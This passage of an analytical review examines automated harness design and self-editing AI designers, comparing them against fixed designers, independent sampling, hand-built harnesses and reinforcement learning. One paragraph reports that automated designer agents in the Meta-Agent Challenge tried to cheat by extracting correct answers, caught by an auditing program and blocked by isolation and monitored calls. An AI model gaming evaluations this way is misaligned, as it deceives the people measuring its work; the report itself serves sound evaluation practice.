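A late designer may also have an advantage because it remembers which fixes worked on the same kind of task, even if it is no better at finding new ones. The researchers therefore tested their designers on a task that none of the designers had worked on: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The grader must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a grade is correct if it matches a human expert's.

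From each of the five DGM-H runs, the researchers took the agent whose descendants improved most on average. An improvement counted for 60 percent of its size after one generation and 36 percent after two. They used only scores from the old tasks, so the choice could not favour agents that happened to be good at grading.

With both parts of the program moved, the median improvement@50 was 0.630, against 0.0 for the original program. But this changes the starting task agent as well as the designer. The researchers therefore also moved each part separately, keeping the designer frozen throughout:

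| Part taken from the earlier runs | Improvement@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Designer only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

The runs that moved only the designer are the right ones to compare with the original program, because they use the same starting agent, model and number of attempts (50) and differ only in the frozen designer. All five late designers did far better than the original designer did in any of its runs. This is strong evidence that DGM-H had produced better designers, and that their improvements were useful beyond the tasks they came from.

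Designers from the hand-customised Darwin Gödel Machine did not carry over in this way. Their median improvement@50 on grading was 0.0, and the best run gained only 0.01. The system's earlier success evidently came more from the researchers' customisation than from anything its agents had learned about design.

The size of the DGM-H gain again has to be interpreted carefully, because the original grader also failed to give answers in the right form. A grader that DGM-H later produced contains an estimate that about 35 percent of solutions deserve full marks and another 35 percent deserve none. If that is right, a grader that always gave one of those marks would score about 0.35. The late designers still achieved much more than a valid format, since in 50 attempts they came close to the 0.670 scored by ProofAutoGrader, a hand-written grader.

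The closest test of how well a late designer improves an agent that already works is a DGM-H run that began with ProofAutoGrader as the task agent and a designer from an earlier run. After 200 rounds, the test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700, or three more correct grades out of 100. On the whole benchmark, which includes tasks used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, many of which ProofAutoGrader had given no marks or full marks. But nobody gave ProofAutoGrader to the original designer, so the experiment does not show whether the late designer was needed for this gain.

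### A quicker start, and nearly the same finish

The researchers also let the designers keep editing themselves on the grading task. Some runs started with agents from the earlier runs and others with the original agent, and all lasted 200 rounds.

The transferred agents also scored 0.0 on grading at first, but they learned faster. Even with frozen designers, they reached 0.630 within 50 attempts, whereas the runs from the original agent ended at 0.610 after 200. Transferred agents that kept editing themselves ended at 0.640, but their 0.03 lead over the runs from the original agent was not statistically significant. Individual results ranged from 0.550 to 0.720 with transfer and from 0.510 to 0.680 without it.

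*Hyperagents* takes this as a sign that improvements can accumulate across runs, and notes that further gains are harder at higher scores. The results are equally consistent with a more modest reading, that earlier experience saves time but does not raise the score a run eventually reaches. Late designers scored 0.630 when frozen and given 50 attempts, and only 0.01 more when given 200 rounds and allowed to keep improving themselves.

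Progress in all these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds. *Hyperagents* suggests that the fixed tasks and scoring may be responsible. The frozen language model may also limit progress, since a designer can change how it uses the model but not what the model knows. The introduction says that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The transfer test could not establish such improvement, because it compares the original designer with only one later designer from each run, and two points cannot show whether improvement was speeding up, slowing down or had stopped.

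### What the designers built

The late designers had written tools for themselves that the original lacked. One tool reads recent evaluation files and adds the success rate and any errors to the designer's prompt. A performance tracker stores every score and compares the average of the last five with that of the five before. Another tool warns when one answer dominates the predictions, as happened with the agent that accepted 99 percent of papers. After a correction, accuracy rose from 49 to 63 percent.

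The most elaborate tool is a persistent memory, which stores conclusions as well as numbers. In one run, it recorded that the agent from round 55 was the most accurate reviewer, at 63 percent, but rejected too many good papers. The round 64 agent was better balanced and scored 61 percent. A later change overcorrected, and the round 66 agent accepted 94 percent of papers and scored only 52 percent. The designer responded by adding specific grounds for rejection and a target rejection rate of 55 to 65 percent.

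Designers also learned what kind of instruction worked. Telling the reviewer to be "rigorous and critical" gave unreliable results. In a later round, the designer replaced this with a checklist of weaknesses and a rule for turning the completed checklist into a decision. For the robot task, the designer listed the variables the simulator provides, which stopped the agent from writing formulas with variables that did not exist. Some designers also planned around the number of rounds left, making large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

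DGM-H built these tools without being asked to, though many of them are standard. Meta-Harness gives its designer stored code, scores and traces from the start, so DGM-H was partly rediscovering what people already build into meta-systems. It is also unclear which tools mattered. After reading the code, the researchers attributed the transfer gains to features such as memory and performance tracking, but they did not remove the tools one at a time to measure their effect.

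DGM-H's own rules for choosing parents scored lower on average than the human-written rule used in the main experiments. In a separate experiment, the system began by choosing parents at random and could rewrite the rule. In all five runs, it soon wrote some version of upper confidence bound selection, a well-known method that favours high scorers but gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The average score over paper review and reward design was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the system's own rules and 0.532 with the human rule. The differences were not statistically significant, but their order gives no reason to think the system could improve on the human rule.

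### Five versions of one designer

*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared designers from several points in a run. Its designer uses GPT-5.6 Sol, and in most of the experiments its task agent uses Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. In each of five rounds, the designer studies the agent's failures, then either retrains the agent's model, rewrites the agent's harness, or guides the agent in revising its own answers. The designer then updates its own library of skills and general principles, along with the instructions for using them. GPT-5.6 Sol stays frozen, but the task agent's model may change, so not all of the gains come from software around a frozen model.

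Zhang and colleagues compared a designer that edits itself with a fixed one on coding, tool use and questions that require a search. The starting agent averaged 37.5 percent. After five rounds, it averaged 45.5 percent with the fixed designer and 51.2 percent with the self-editing one. Most of the difference was in coding, where self-editing added 10.6 points, compared with 3.9 in tool use and 2.7 in search questions.

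They then had the original designer and four later versions each modify the same starting agent:

| Version of the designer | What it chose to change | Average score | Gain over the starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Harness | 41.1% | 3.6 points |
| After one round | Harness | 40.8% | 3.3 points |
| After two rounds | Model | 47.8% | 10.3 points |
| After three rounds | Answers | 49.8% | 12.3 points |
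| After four rounds | Harness | 51.3% | 13.8 points |

The last version gained nearly four times as much as the original and scored about the same as the complete five-round run. Both versions changed the harness, so the choice of remedy does not explain the difference. Taken at face value, these results show that the designer improved a great deal.

However, part of the gain may come from remembered solutions. During the run, the designer had learned that this agent sometimes returned an explanation instead of a program, and it had stored a way to prevent this. Reusing a stored fix is useful, but it is not evidence that the designer has become better at fixing new faults. The test questions came from different benchmarks than most of the training tasks, but the starting agent and the three kinds of task were the same. *Hyperagents* controlled for this better by moving its designers to an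 unfamiliar task.

The comparison also gives only one score for each version, and chance may affect these scores considerably. In the main run, the average score after the original designer's first change to the harness was 32.2 percent, below the starting agent's 37.5 percent. In the comparison, its change to the harness produced 41.1 percent. If both changes began from the same agent, as the descriptions suggest, the same designer's results differed by about 9 points, nearly as much as the difference of about 10 points between the original and final versions. The version that chose to revise answers also had an advantage, because its agent was allowed an extra attempt on each test task.

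Zhang and colleagues also ran the Hyperagents method on their tasks. With Qwen3-4B it averaged 41.3 percent, between AFlow (40.0) and MermaidFlow (43.6), two systems that search for harnesses with a fixed designer. With the larger Qwen3-8B it averaged 53.6 percent, again between the two. Self-editing gave no visible advantage over fixed designers here, though these too are single scores. RSIFlow did better than all three, but none of the three could retrain the task agent's model.

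### A third level above the designer

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) separates editing the harness from editing the designer. One frozen model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plays text-based games through a harness, acts as the designer that rewrites the harness, and, at a third level, rewrites the designer's strategy. The strategy covers which earlier harness to build on, how to change it, which versions to keep and which to submit at the end. The code that runs the third level stays fixed, so the system can improve its designer but not the procedure that improves the designer.

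Zhou allowed the model to reason at length while editing but not while playing. A better score therefore cannot come from the model simply thinking longer during the games. In the fixed-designer control, the third level was off. These are the average percentages of each game completed:

| Game | Starting harness | Fixed designer | Self-editing designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 42.0 | 77.3 | 81.3 |
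| Crafter | 11.6 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| TextWorld | 40.0 | 46.0 | 65.0 |
| MiniHack | 0.8 | 5.8 | 15.8 |
| NLE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The self-editing designer did better on every game, but each result comes from a single search, and Zhou's error margins cover variation between plays with the finished harness, not between searches. Chance could matter a good deal, because the largest improvement usually came in the first of the five rounds, before the third level had changed anything. Both conditions had the same designer at that point, so a lucky first round could look like an effect of self-editing.

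TextWorld, which has the largest difference, has a further problem. Zhou's list of settings shows the third level as off for that game, which conflicts with the 19-point gain attributed to that level. Without TextWorld, the average advantage of self-editing falls from 8.3 points to 5.6.

The self-editing designer's advantage almost disappeared on held-out puzzles from BabaIsAI, a game in which the player can change the rules. It scored 0.98 on one group of puzzles, 1.00 on another and 0.36 on the hardest, compared with 1.00, 0.96 and 0.34 for the fixed designer. The first two groups left almost no room for a better designer to score higher, but the hardest left plenty. Zhou did not give early and late designers the same starting harness, so even the larger differences on the other games do not measure the designer directly.

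### How much a fixed designer achieves

The fixed-designer controls can be put on a common scale by dividing the fixed designer's gain by the self-editing designer's gain:

| System | What the designer can change about itself | Fixed designer's share of the gain | Designers compared from a common start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | Its whole program | None in paper review, about half in reward design | Yes, on an unfamiliar task |
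| RSIFlow | Its skills, principles and instructions for using them | 58% | Yes, on familiar kinds of task |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Its search strategy | 63% | No |

In the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the fixed designer achieved a similar share of the improvement on software issues, almost two-thirds. Paper review is the exception, probably because the fixed designer rarely got past the formatting fault. Where the first designer was competent enough to make progress, ordinary optimisation produced at least half of the improvement.

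Even the remaining share probably overstates the benefit of self-editing, because improving the designer uses computing that the fixed designer does not get. In Hierarchical Self-Improvement, for example, the third level can take up to 50 steps in each round, on top of the 80 allowed for editing the harness. A fairer control would let the fixed designer spend those 50 steps on more changes to the harness.

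## Whether automated design is faster or cheaper than the alternatives

Searching for a harness takes time and money whether or not the designer edits itself. Whether the search is fast or cheap depends on what else the same resources could achieve. A team could ask the same language model for many separate designs and keep the best one, or have an engineer write the harness by hand. It could also keep the existing harness and either train the model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, or wait for a stronger model.

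### What each comparison must hold equal

To compare a search with independent sampling (best-of-N), experimenters should use the same designing model, starting material and number of evaluations for both. To compare a search with an engineer, they should give the automatically designed harness and the engineer's harness the same model, tools and spending limit per question. They should also count the working hours on both sides, including the hours people spent building the meta-system.

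A comparison with reinforcement learning should give both methods the same starting model, harness, training tasks and total compute. Papers usually count rollouts, which are scored attempts at a task, instead of compute. In *P^2O* (2026), plain reinforcement learning makes eight attempts at each training question per pass through the data. A combined method makes six and uses the equivalent of the other two to search for better prompts. That share includes the calls that analyse failures, which many rollout counts leave out.

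A fair comparison also gives both methods the same instructions. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs, on packing 26 circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Three runs are few, but if only one of two methods gets the hints, its lead may come from the hints rather than from how it searches.

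### Designs that ignore one another

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou ran the comparison with independent sampling in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They followed the ADAS setup, with GPT-4o writing 30 agents per search and GPT-3.5 running them. Every designer began with the same seven hand-made agents and their scores. One designer then saw every agent it had written, as in ADAS. Another saw only the seven best agents so far, and another never saw any of its own work. These are the average test scores over three runs:

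| What the designer saw | DROP (reading) | MGSM (mathematics) | MMLU (many subjects) | GPQA (science) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No design, best starting agent | 64.8 | 38.4 | 62.8 | 30.0 | 49.0 |
| All its earlier agents | 71.9 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 29.7 | 52.2 |
| None of its earlier agents | 72.6 | 51.8 | 67.8 | 31.3 | 55.9 |
| Only the seven best agents | 73.2 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 28.5 | 55.2 |

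All three designers improved on the best starting agent, but the one that saw all its earlier designs scored 3.7 points lower than the one that saw none. Most of that difference comes from mathematics. On the other three datasets the average difference is only 1.3 points, which could easily be chance with three runs. It is safer to conclude that the earlier designs didn't help than that they did harm.

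Ignoring earlier designs also saved money. The designer that saw all of them had to read a longer archive each round, so each new design cost more than the last, and its agents were the most expensive to run. Independent designs can also run at the same time, while a search needs each round's results before starting the next.

By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the Meta-Harness designer beat independent sampling, but only when it could choose which traces of earlier runs to open. The ADAS-style designer had no traces, so it may have learned too little from its earlier agents. The Meta-Harness designer also ran on a much stronger model, and GPT-4o might not have used traces well even if it had received them.

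Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling of harnesses with two search methods, ADAS and ShinkaEvolve. The harnesses used GPT-4.1 nano to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. ADAS could evaluate up to 90 harnesses and ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60, while independent sampling had only 50. They selected each method's winner on the 2024 questions and tested it on the 2025 questions. Based on ten repeats of the test, ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 49 percent chance of beating the independently sampled one in a single run.

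Learning from earlier attempts was more useful in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours per contest. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, in only 2 of 10 contests. A simple method that shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs matched or beat AIDE in 6 of 10. So earlier attempts can help even when the method doesn't select the best ones.

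Simple methods can also be faster. On nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each, independent sampling and the random-selection method took between one and three hours per problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The random-selection method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the problems, and independent sampling did so on four.

### When a design pays for itself

Even a search that finds a better harness may not recover its cost. Let C0 be the cost of the search, C1 the cost of answering one question with the new harness, and C2 the cost with the existing one. Let p1 and p2 be the shares of questions that the new and existing harnesses answer correctly. On n questions, the new harness costs C0 + n·C1 in total and gives n·p1 correct answers. The existing harness costs C2/p2 per correct answer, however many questions there are. The two have the same cost per correct answer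 when

(C0 + n·C1) / (n·p1) = C2/p2

Solving for n gives the break-even point:

n = C0 / (p1·C2/p2 − C1)

The new harness can break even only if the denominator is positive, which happens only when the harness raises accuracy by a larger factor than it raises the cost per question.

Suppose a search costs $300, the figure that Gideoni and colleagues give for an ADAS run. The other numbers here are invented. Both harnesses cost one cent per question, and the new one answers 72 percent correctly instead of 65. The old harness would cost about 1.108 cents to produce as many correct answers as the new one produces for one cent. The new harness therefore saves about 0.108 cents per question, and the search pays for itself after about 279,000 questions. If the new harness cost 1.2 cents per question, the search would never pay for itself.

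El and colleagues found that automated design broke even after about 15,000 questions on DROP and MMLU, but only with the designer that ignored its earlier agents. On the other two datasets, and with the other two designers, the search never recovered its cost, however many questions the agents answered. The designed agents cost more to run than the starting ones, and the gains in accuracy were usually too small to make up for it. Poetiq's ARC harness would also fail to break even by this measure, even if finding it had cost nothing, because it multiplied the cost per puzzle by 38 but the share solved by only 1.7.

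One objection is that a correct answer may be worth far more than the computing that produced it. El and colleagues accept that their measure best suits tasks with a reliable checker. With a checker, a user can run a cheap agent repeatedly until it succeeds, so the price per correct answer matters most. Without a checker, the user doesn't know which answers to retry and has a good reason to pay more for a harness that is right the first time.

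If each correct answer is worth v, the search pays for itself after a different number of questions:

n = C0 / ((p1 − p2)·v − (C1 − C2))

In the invented case, valuing each correct answer at $1 reduces the break-even point from 279,000 questions to about 4,300. The version that costs 1.2 cents per question never breaks even on computing costs alone, but at this value it would pay for itself after about 4,400 questions. The original formula in effect assumes that a correct answer is worth only what the existing harness spends to get one, here about 1.5 cents. That value may be realistic for sorting routine messages, but hardly for repairing software that a business depends on.

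### Harnesses built by hand

In the AIME experiment, a simple hand-made harness beat all the automated searches. It asked the model each question five or ten times and returned the most common answer. The winners of the automated searches scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while the majority-vote harness dropped only about 5. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the searches had also chosen harnesses whose 2024 scores were partly luck.

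More testing reduces the role of luck, but it is expensive. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that evaluating one harness typically costs $1 to $10. Getting the typical error on the 2025 questions down to half a point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, or over 20 times the usual cost. They found it cheaper to retest only the most promising fifth of the candidates and to favour those that did well consistently. With this change, independent sampling found a harness about as good as a majority vote over ten answers, which an engineer could write in minutes.

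In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents such as Claude Code build harnesses for five kinds of task. Each agent worked alone in a restricted environment, where it could write code and request scores on a development set. It had 12 hours for mathematics, science and competitive programming, and 24 hours for software issues and terminal tasks. The researchers then ran the finished harness on hidden test tasks. The harnesses ran on Qwen3-8B for the first three kinds of task and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the other two.

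The table shows the best automated designer on each kind of task, averaged over three runs:

| Task | Best automated designer | Its average score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Science (GPQA) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.2% | 59.7% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Software issues (SWE-bench) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.9% | 63.7% |
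| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 32.6% |

These results overstate how well automated design performs, because the table gives only the best of seven or nine designers for each task. Only five of the 39 combinations of designer and task beat the human baseline. The baseline for software and terminal tasks is Terminus-2, an established harness. For the other three tasks, it appears to be a minimal agent with standard prompts, so failing to beat it is a worse result than failing to beat a carefully engineered system.

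The designers were also unreliable. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation across the three runs was above 10 points, while the largest for a human baseline was 5.3. Opus 4.6's three software harnesses scored 60.0, 51.2 and 21.6 percent. Sonnet 4.6 produced two science harnesses that scored over 56 percent and one that scored zero. Some of the zeros came from harnesses that ran out of time and lost every answer because they had not saved any. The averages understate what a team could get by discarding failed harnesses and running the search again, but each new search takes another day and more computing.

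The best designs were simple. For mathematics, science and programming, they sampled several answers in parallel with varied prompts and took a vote. For software and terminal tasks, they ran a short loop with a few tools and prompted the model once, near the end, to check that it had met every requirement. An engineer who knew these techniques could probably write one of these designs in much less than a day.

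The Challenge doesn't show which approach is cheaper, because nobody gave engineers the same 12 or 24 hours or recorded how long the human-built baselines took to build. Terminus-2 probably took much longer than a day, but many users benefit from that work. In the experiment, a day of unsupervised design with these models usually failed to match a good existing harness. That may change quickly, since Opus 4.7 scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6 on terminal tasks and finished in 46 percent less time.

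Automated design also adds the expense of guarding against cheating, which an engineer would not. In five runs, an auditing program caught the automated designer trying to cheat, for example by extracting the correct answers. The attempts did not raise any test scores, but only because Lu, Wang and colleagues had kept the answers in a separate container and routed all model calls through a monitored connection. A company that runs its own search needs similar protection.

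Other comparisons are more favourable to automation. *MetaAgent* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2025) describes a designer that plans a team of agents from a general description of a task and then merges redundant steps. On machine-learning tasks, its system reached 97 percent of the average performance of the best hand-designed system. The designer needs no search set or long series of evaluations, so each design should cost little. A system that scores slightly lower can still be worth having if it saves weeks of engineering.

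Automation can also reduce running costs. GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts after reading records of failures, raised a DeepSeek model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 85.2 to 90.8 percent, according to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026). A hand-written prompt gained 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant. The GEPA prompt also reduced the average response time by 30 percent, mainly by telling the model to give only the final answer after its reasoning. When a prompt makes answers both better and cheaper, the savings will eventually cover the cost of finding it. But the result comes from a single GEPA run, and part of the gain came from rules about answer format, which an engineer could also have written.

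### Training the model instead

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared prompt rewriting with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, using only the scores. In GEPA, a language model reads the attempts, along with any feedback such as error messages, and rewrites a prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt on a few tasks and runs it on the whole validation set only if it beats the old prompt on those tasks. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that score highest on at least one validation task, so a prompt that is best at only one task can still be chosen.

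GEPA changes only the prompts, so it searches a much narrower range of harnesses than Meta-Harness does. With Qwen3 8B as the model, these were the test scores:

| Benchmark | Starting prompts | GRPO (24,000 rollouts) | GEPA | Rollouts for GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
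| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO, using about a sixth as many rollouts. It scored higher on five of the six benchmarks, though its lead on LiveBench-Math was tiny, and GRPO scored clearly higher on the sixth, AIME.

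Agrawal and colleagues also say that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best prompt. The whole search used 3,593, because nobody could know in advance that later rollouts wouldn't find a better prompt. Counting all of them, the saving was about sevenfold. IFBench is also an odd benchmark for measuring the advantage, since GRPO left the model slightly worse than before.

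Reinforcement learning might have done better with more training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects with GRPO have used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, so 24,000 is modest. But GEPA had an even smaller rollout budget on every benchmark. The rollout count also leaves out the compute used to rewrite prompts in GEPA and to update weights in GRPO. For a team that can run only a few thousand rollouts, the result is good evidence for trying prompt optimization before reinforcement learning.

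GEPA also needs a minimum budget. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports tests of GEPA with a budget of 250. On the main model, 15 of 21 runs used the whole budget and returned the original five-word prompt. When the budget rose to 1,000, only 5 percent of runs returned the original prompt, and the average score rose by 4.8 points.

But *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with Agrawal among its lead authors, concludes that changing prompts alone typically can't match the gains from changing weights. The researchers alternated between GEPA and reinforcement learning, then tested the new weights and new prompts separately. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 47.2 percent, almost entirely because of the weights. On a hard version of HoVer, the new weights alone scored 11.6 percent and the new prompts alone 10.6,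 but together they scored 21.2.

The mathematics result probably makes prompts look weaker than they are, because the experiment used a specially prepared model that was poor at following instructions. Still, it shows that a prompt helps little when the model can't do what the prompt asks. On HoVer, the weights and prompts seem to have contributed different things, since neither did well alone.

The combined method matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone in 1.4 to 3 times fewer training steps, then surpassed it on all three main tasks. The step count leaves out the cost of the prompt searches that the combined method runs between steps. But the higher final accuracy suggests that a team with enough money for training should use both reinforcement learning and prompt search.

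Training can also make it harder for a model to learn later tasks, which rollout counts don't measure. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Tiwari and colleagues trained the same model on HoVer, where its accuracy fell to nearly zero within 40 steps and did not recover. The model trained with the combined method learned HoVer about as well as one with no earlier training. This somewhat supports Poetiq's argument against repeated retraining, since a team can replace a prompt or harness without changing what the model can learn next.

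### Six methods on one budget

Even if automated design is worth paying for, it is unclear whether to search over whole harnesses or only over prompts. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on four benchmarks in which a model writes database queries or Python code. All six started from the same prompts and had roughly the same number of rollouts, between 3,600 and 5,400 depending on the benchmark. All except Meta-Harness change only the text the model receives. The paper's new method, also called HERO, learns from both successful and failed programs, and accepts a new prompt only if it fixes clearly more failures than it causes on separate tasks.

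These are the average shares of test problems solved across the four benchmarks, in percent:

| Method | With GPT-5 | With GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| Meta-Harness | 56.6 | 60.7 |
| ACE | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| MIPROv2 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| GEPA | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| SkillOpt | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| HERO | 64.1 | 63.8 |

With GPT-5, Meta-Harness gained almost nothing, and on two benchmarks it scored below the starting prompt. It replaced the original harness only if a candidate did better during the search, so the candidates it chose on those two benchmarks must have looked better in the search than they were. With GPT-5.4, it gained 9.3 points on CypherBench, where the model queries large graph databases, but scored slightly below the starting prompt on the other three benchmarks.

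The budget may explain part of this. It allowed Meta-Harness only 4 to 11 rounds, compared with about 20 in a typical search by Lee and colleagues. Each task also calls for one short program, so an elaborate harness has less to do than it would in a long terminal job. The team that invented HERO also adapted the rival methods to these benchmarks, and it may have known better how to get good results from its own method. Still, with a few thousand rollouts on these tasks, rewriting the prompt usually worked better than rewriting the whole harness.

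With the same number of rollouts, Meta-Harness took about 24 hours on one of the Python benchmarks and ACE took about 12. The budget also excluded the designer's own reading and writing, which is substantial when the designer is a coding agent that explores files. Counting that work would make Meta-Harness look less cost-effective.

The finished prompts also differed in what they cost to use. ACE's prompts averaged about 35,900 tokens, compared with 1,900 for HERO, and the model has to process the prompt again for every question unless the provider stores it. A longer prompt raises C1 in the break-even formula, so it needs a larger gain in accuracy to pay for itself. A larger search did not reliably improve results. When HERO tried 12 candidates per round instead of 4 on one set of database questions, its score fell from 63.6 to 62.8 percent.

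## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and stronger models

Money spent searching for a harness is recovered only while the harness stays useful, and tasks and models keep changing. A harness can carry over to new problems of the same kind, which a test set measures, and to other models of the same period. Lee and colleagues' retrieval harness and Poetiq's programming harness both helped models they were not tuned on. The third kind of transfer is to later, stronger models.

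Lasting progress needs the third kind, because AI companies release new models every few months. Suppose a harness adds 10 points to the score of today's model, and next year's model scores 15 points higher than today's without a harness. If the harness still adds 10 points, the new model with the harness scores 25 points above today's model alone. If it adds nothing, the harness gave its owner less than a year's lead, and the next search has to start from scratch.

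### Fewer points, or less room for them

On LiveCodeBench Pro, Poetiq's harness added the most points to Kimi K2.6, the weakest of three models, and the fewest to GPT-5.5, the strongest. It seems to lose its value as models improve. But GPT-5.5 already scored 89.6 percent alone, so no harness could have added more than 10.4 points. A fairer measure is the share of the model's errors that the harness removed:

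share of errors removed = (score with harness − score alone) / (100 − score alone)

| Model | Points gained | Most it could gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.9 | 50.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.3 | 21.4 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 41% |

With the harness, Kimi gained seven times as many points as GPT-5.5, but the share of its errors that the harness removed was only about one and a half times as large. That difference depends on very few problems. If the benchmark has 164 problems, GPT-5.5 failed about 17 alone and 10 with the harness. Solving three more would have raised its share of errors removed to Kimi's level.

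The harness removed only 36 percent of the errors of Gemini 3 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the share of errors removed doesn't fall steadily as models get stronger. Much of the drop in points gained therefore comes from stronger models already scoring closer to the maximum. The harness may also help stronger models somewhat less, since the problems they still fail are probably harder to solve.

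*Harness-Zero* (2026) reports another example on the chemistry task USPTO. Compared with a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, harnesses designed with Meta-Harness raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 33 to 58 percent and that of the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 16 to 48 percent. The weaker model gained 7 more points, but the harnesses removed almost the same share of each model's errors, 37 percent for DeepSeek and 38 percent for Qwen.

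### Paying for help a model doesn't need

A strong model may make no errors for a harness to remove. *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) tested a hand-built harness on one programming task, building a service that finds products for a shopping application. The harness gave the agent detailed specifications and examples before it started, and ran tests while it worked. A service counted as a success only if it passed all 178 tests in a separate set.

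OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs with the harness and all ten without it. With the harness, it used 10.5 times as many tokens, took nearly three times as long, and cost $2.68 per run instead of $0.41. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in only three of ten runs without the harness, but in all ten with it. If the harness made no difference, the chance that all seven failures would fall in the runs without it would be about 1 in 650.

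Ten successful runs are too few to rule out occasional failures by GPT-6 Sol that the harness might prevent. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would still pass all ten runs about one time in nine. On this job, though, using the harness would have cost a GPT-6 Sol user almost seven times as much for no visible benefit.

Luna with the harness cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol without it. The harness was therefore worth having, but it let a cheap model do something a better model could already do.

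### The case for leaving decisions to the model

Jain's result fits the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but more general methods eventually work better. *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this has now happened with harnesses. A typical harness prescribes how to approach a task, how long a command may run and what to remember before the model has seen the task. The paper argues that such rules help weaker models but restrict stronger ones.

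Their own harness, also called Freehand, leaves these decisions to the model. Its prompt describes the working environment in about 200 words and prescribes no procedure. The model has a single tool, a command line, and sets its own time limit for each command. It can edit the file containing its history, so it controls what stays in it. After every turn, a meter shows the length of that history, the money spent and the time taken. *Microsoft's Freehand Beats Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI* (Faisal, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's Codex, which starts with about 15,100 tokens of fixed instructions and 23 tools.

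Zeng and colleagues tested Freehand with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon on five benchmarks, which had 946 tasks in total in areas such as computer security, scientific computing and office automation. In all 11 combinations of model and benchmark that they tried, Freehand scored higher than the harness from the model's developer. Its lead averaged 5.1 points, and it cost 49 percent less. The widest lead was on desktop tasks, where GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2 percent with Freehand and 68.3 percent with Codex.

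Winning all 11 comparisons is a consistent result, but the comparisons share models and benchmarks, so they aren't independent. A follow-up experiment described by Antipov (2026) in *Хватит командовать нейросетями. Microsoft почти вдвое сократила расходы на работу ИИ* gives a better idea of the cause. The researchers put Codex's instructions and tools into Freehand and repeated the research and engineering tasks. The score fell from 67.5 to 63.7 percent, and the average cost rose by 68 percent. The drop is only about four tasks in 105, so the extra cost is more striking. Removing the model's control of its memory affected accuracy much less.

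A fixed rule can waste money. In one long calculation, Mini-SWE-agent limited each command to 30 seconds, so the model checked on the running job 334 times and spent $70.77. With Freehand, the model allowed one command up to 24 minutes and finished the calculation for $2.28.

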